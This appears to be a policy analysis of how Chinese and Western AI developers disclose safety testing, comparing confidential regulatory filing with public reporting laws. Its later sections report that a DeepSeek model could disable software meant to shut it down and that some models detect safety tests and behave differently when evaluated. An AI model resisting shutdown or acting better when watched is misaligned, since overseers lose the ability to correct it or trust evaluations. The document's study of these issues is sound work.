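The nine companies include both large platforms such as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu and start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun, so their combined total can hide big differences. They averaged about 95 releases each, so the count probably includes many small variants and updates. If each size of a model counts as a release, a company that uploads six sizes and publishes tests of only the largest has disclosed results for one release in six, even if the other five are too weak to do much harm. The share for flagship models could therefore be well above 3.6%.

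Companies could have privately tested the models in the 813 releases that had no disclosure, and some certainly did, because filing requires a safety assessment.

### What companies publish about their best models

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers fewer models in more detail. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts used it to grade the companies. The table gives the overall scores, out of 4.3, and two of the six subject grades. A safety framework is a document in which a company explains how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them.

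| Company | Home | Overall score | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Published safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | UK/US | 2.01 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | D | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | D | No |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | D | Yes |
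| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | D- | No |

The F grades for risk assessment reflect how little the companies had published. The institute looked for tests of five dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming against humans, and manipulation. It found none for DeepSeek V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. It recorded that Z.ai had released the same version of GLM-5 that went through the company's final safety evaluations, but it found no details of those evaluations. Z.ai therefore seems to have tested the model without publishing the results.

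Z.ai did publish one relevant number, GLM-5's score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find weaknesses in real software. The institute did not count this as risk assessment because Z.ai reported it as a measure of ability. Anthropic also used CyberGym in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, alongside other hacking tests and the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a corporate network. Anthropic concluded that the model was about as capable at hacking as its predecessor. Z.ai could have added a similar conclusion about GLM-5 with very little extra work.

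Anthropic's biological tests would be harder to copy. Nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probed Opus 4.7 for help with known weapons. Other tests covered long virology tasks and whether the model could design DNA that evades screening by companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic ran some tests on versions without the usual training to refuse, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. It judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons. It could not be confident about the lower threshold for known weapons, an uncertainty that a pass-or-fail result would not have shown, and it called for strong safeguards.

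Even this card has gaps. Anthropic ran no controlled trial of how much Opus 4.7 helps people do harm, and the reviewers criticised the lack of an independent audit. The institute also has to assume that company reports are truthful.

There are exceptions among Chinese developers. DeepSeek included safety tests in its paper on R1, which *Nature* published in September 2025, eight months after the model's release. The index's reviewers credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, although the evidence on Qwen 3.5 Max contains nothing on scheming. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy on assessing severe risks came after the index. It is a promising step, but readers need test results as well as a company's plan for testing. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that safety is becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat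 as a side issue.

### Tests by other Chinese organisations

Outside testers make up for some of the missing reports. Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote a roughly 100-page assessment of about 20 Chinese and Western models, which shows that Chinese researchers can do this work and publish it. According to Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, their findings resembled those of Western laboratories. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (October 2026) reported that a Chinese safety group found DeepSeek's latest model had better safety controls than earlier ones but could still disable software meant to shut it down.

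The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, runs a regular safety benchmark. Companies register their models, and the academy tests them in June and July, then issues certificates and publicises results (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). CAICT also released benchmark results for AI agents in the second quarter of 2026 (ChinAI, *Around the Horn (26th episode)*). A private group, SuperCLUE, published its first safety benchmark in September 2023 (ChinAI, *Abandoned?*).

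These benchmarks are more useful when the testers name the models. Anonymous scores can show that the industry is improving, but a buyer can't use them to avoid the worst model. A certificate identifies a company that passed but doesn't necessarily show by how much. Companies that volunteer for testing may also be the ones that expect to do well.

Some public findings are even vaguer. In July 2026, a data company and the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics presented a test of how well models from around the world guard against scientific and technological hazards. Xinhua's *大语言模型“安全体检”报告为AI治理提供参考* (2026) summarised the result as some of the models having multiple safety hazards in certain contexts.

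### Does filing take the place of publication?

Confidential regulation could plausibly replace public reporting. The CAC can keep a product off the Chinese market, so a company has good reason to focus on satisfying it. After building question banks and going through several rounds of adjustment, the company may see little point in writing a second report for outsiders. It may not want to publish the report it wrote for the CAC either, since a high score for refusing questions about separatism would do little to reassure a customer in Germany.

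The Future of Life Institute offers some support for this view, suggesting that Chinese companies make few voluntary safety commitments partly because regulators expect different things of them. In its index, the institute also urges Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek to move beyond "passive deference to regulation", and attributes their ratings largely to the regulatory environment rather than to their own leadership on safety. This attribution implies that Chinese regulation raised their ratings, even if it also made them less inclined to publish.

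A filing with the regulator can replace a public report only if it covers the same subjects, and the tests the state requires mainly measure how often a model gives prohibited answers. If DeepSeek published nothing about biological risks because it had told the regulator instead, it must have run tests that no rule required. It seems at least as likely that it ran no such tests, or ran them and saw no reason to tell anyone. Regulation could still have contributed to the lack of publication by keeping DeepSeek's safety staff busy with prohibited content.

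Disclosure also varies among companies that face the same rules. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, and reviewers found it more transparent than its Chinese peers, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not reply. So companies have some choice, but this does not rule out the regulatory explanation, because the same rules could discourage every company from publishing and still leave some more open than others.

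xAI and Mistral are more telling, since neither is a Chinese company going through the CAC's procedure for its home market. Mistral disclosed so little that it also got an F for risk assessment, and its overall score was below those of all three Chinese companies. xAI published some test results but still scored below Z.ai and Alibaba overall. A company can evidently neglect public reporting without a confidential regulator to report to.

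Like the Chinese companies, these two are trying to catch up with the leaders. A company in that position may feel it has little time for long tests, and if its models are weaker, it may think it has less to warn people about. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a DeepSeek researcher who explained that he kept working because other companies would develop their models even if he held up training. A team deciding whether to delay a launch for more tests could easily reason the same way.

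Cost is also a factor, mostly for start-ups, since Alibaba and Tencent can afford to hire biologists. A company may not think even a cheap test is worth publishing, because a bad result gives journalists and competitors something to quote, while a rival that publishes nothing escapes criticism.

Voluntary pledges have not overcome these incentives. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul that included publishing a safety framework, but it still had none when the institute collected its evidence. One reviewer dismissed such commitments by companies without frameworks as "generic and used only as a reference". Among Western companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous.

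The lack of a duty to publish probably explains Chinese developers' disclosure practices better than the duty to file does. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, which suggests that the law influenced even companies that were already fairly open. Mistral fits this explanation less well because it is based in the EU and has published no framework, though it may publish one once the EU enforces its rules.

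Splitting SemiAnalysis's count by date and by type of release would give better evidence of whether filing discourages publication. If it does, public results should have become rarer, relative to those of foreign companies, after the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. They should also be more common for models that a company only uploaded as open weights than for models behind its mainland chatbots. Neither prediction can be checked from the published totals.

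### Laws that require publication

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. According to the provisions reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have similar provisions. Only nine of the 857 Chinese releases had results published by the time SB 53 would require them, though the law would not apply to most of those models.

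California's SB 53 does not exempt foreign companies, but it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish risk assessments. Alibaba and Tencent easily exceed the revenue threshold, but some start-ups may not. A shortage of advanced chips may keep many Chinese models below the computing threshold. California would also find it hard to collect a penalty from a company with no staff or assets in the United States.

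The EU's AI Act reaches further, applying to developers that place general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. It sets extra duties for the most capable models. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories promise to evaluate severe risks with state-of-the-art methods and to try hard to bring out the model's full capabilities, for example by giving it tools or more time to reason. A Chinese company that declines to sign would still have to meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

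However, the code mostly requires reporting to a regulator. Signatories send their full reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary. In this respect the European system is closer to Chinese filing than to SB 53, though an important difference from Chinese filing is that it covers catastrophic risks.

### What each kind of assessment can check or stop

| | Confidential assessment, as in China | Public report, as under SB 53 |
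|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Can test the model without its filters, demand changes and delay a mainland service | Can read the summary and compare companies, but gains no power to stop a launch from the report alone |
| Foreign user of open weights | Learns at most that a service using the model passed | Can see which dangers the developer tested and add safeguards or choose another model |
| Independent researcher | Cannot see the questions, scores or failed attempts | Can criticise the methods, repeat some tests and dispute the conclusions |

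Foreign users would benefit most from public reports. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes Chinese open-weight models as unavoidable in the global AI market, and developers worldwide build on Alibaba's Qwen. These users often run a model without the filters that the company applies to its own chatbot, and they cannot find out from the CAC what its examiners found.

Open weights let researchers test a model without the developer's permission. They can train it to stop refusing and then measure its knowledge, which outsiders usually can't do with a closed Western model. They can also test how it responds to harmful requests. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public evaluations with a test of whether common tricks get past a model's refusals. But most of this work starts after release, when the weights can't be recalled.

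Confidential inspections can find problems that outsiders can't discover by reading a system card. In December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security announced that more than 60% of the AI companies it had inspected that year had problems with their training data (Faisal, 2026, *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms*). But the bureau did not name the companies or disclose how many it had inspected, so customers can't tell whether they use an affected product.

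Chinese filing covers public services, and SB 53's transparency report is due at deployment, so both could miss a model that a company never releases. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies whether a written policy required them to notify outside authorities when a model, even an unreleased one, exceeded their own limit for unacceptable risk.

Developers have good reasons to keep some findings secret. A full account of how a model helped with a pathogen could teach others the method, and criminals can use a working way to bypass safeguards until someone fixes it. Test questions also lose their value if developers can train on them. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-5.5 on 350 virology questions that an outside group had kept private.

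These reasons justify withholding the dangerous details, but seldom the result. A developer can publish what it tested, how the model compared with experts and what safeguards it added, and give the rest to a regulator. A published score could direct criminals to the most dangerous open-weight model, but they can already download and test several. For most models, a public summary with a confidential annex would serve users better than either document alone.

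The reliability of both documents depends on the tests behind them. In June 2026, the research lab Neo Research found that Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could tell when someone was evaluating them (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months, according to Chow (2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*).

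A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. This problem is probably worst for tests of scheming, which are meant to show how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. Public reports have a modest advantage here, because a developer can explain how it looked for the problem. Google DeepMind's staff, for instance, read transcripts of some tests for signs that Gemini recognised it was being evaluated. Outsiders who learn that a model often recognised the test can at least give its good results less weight.
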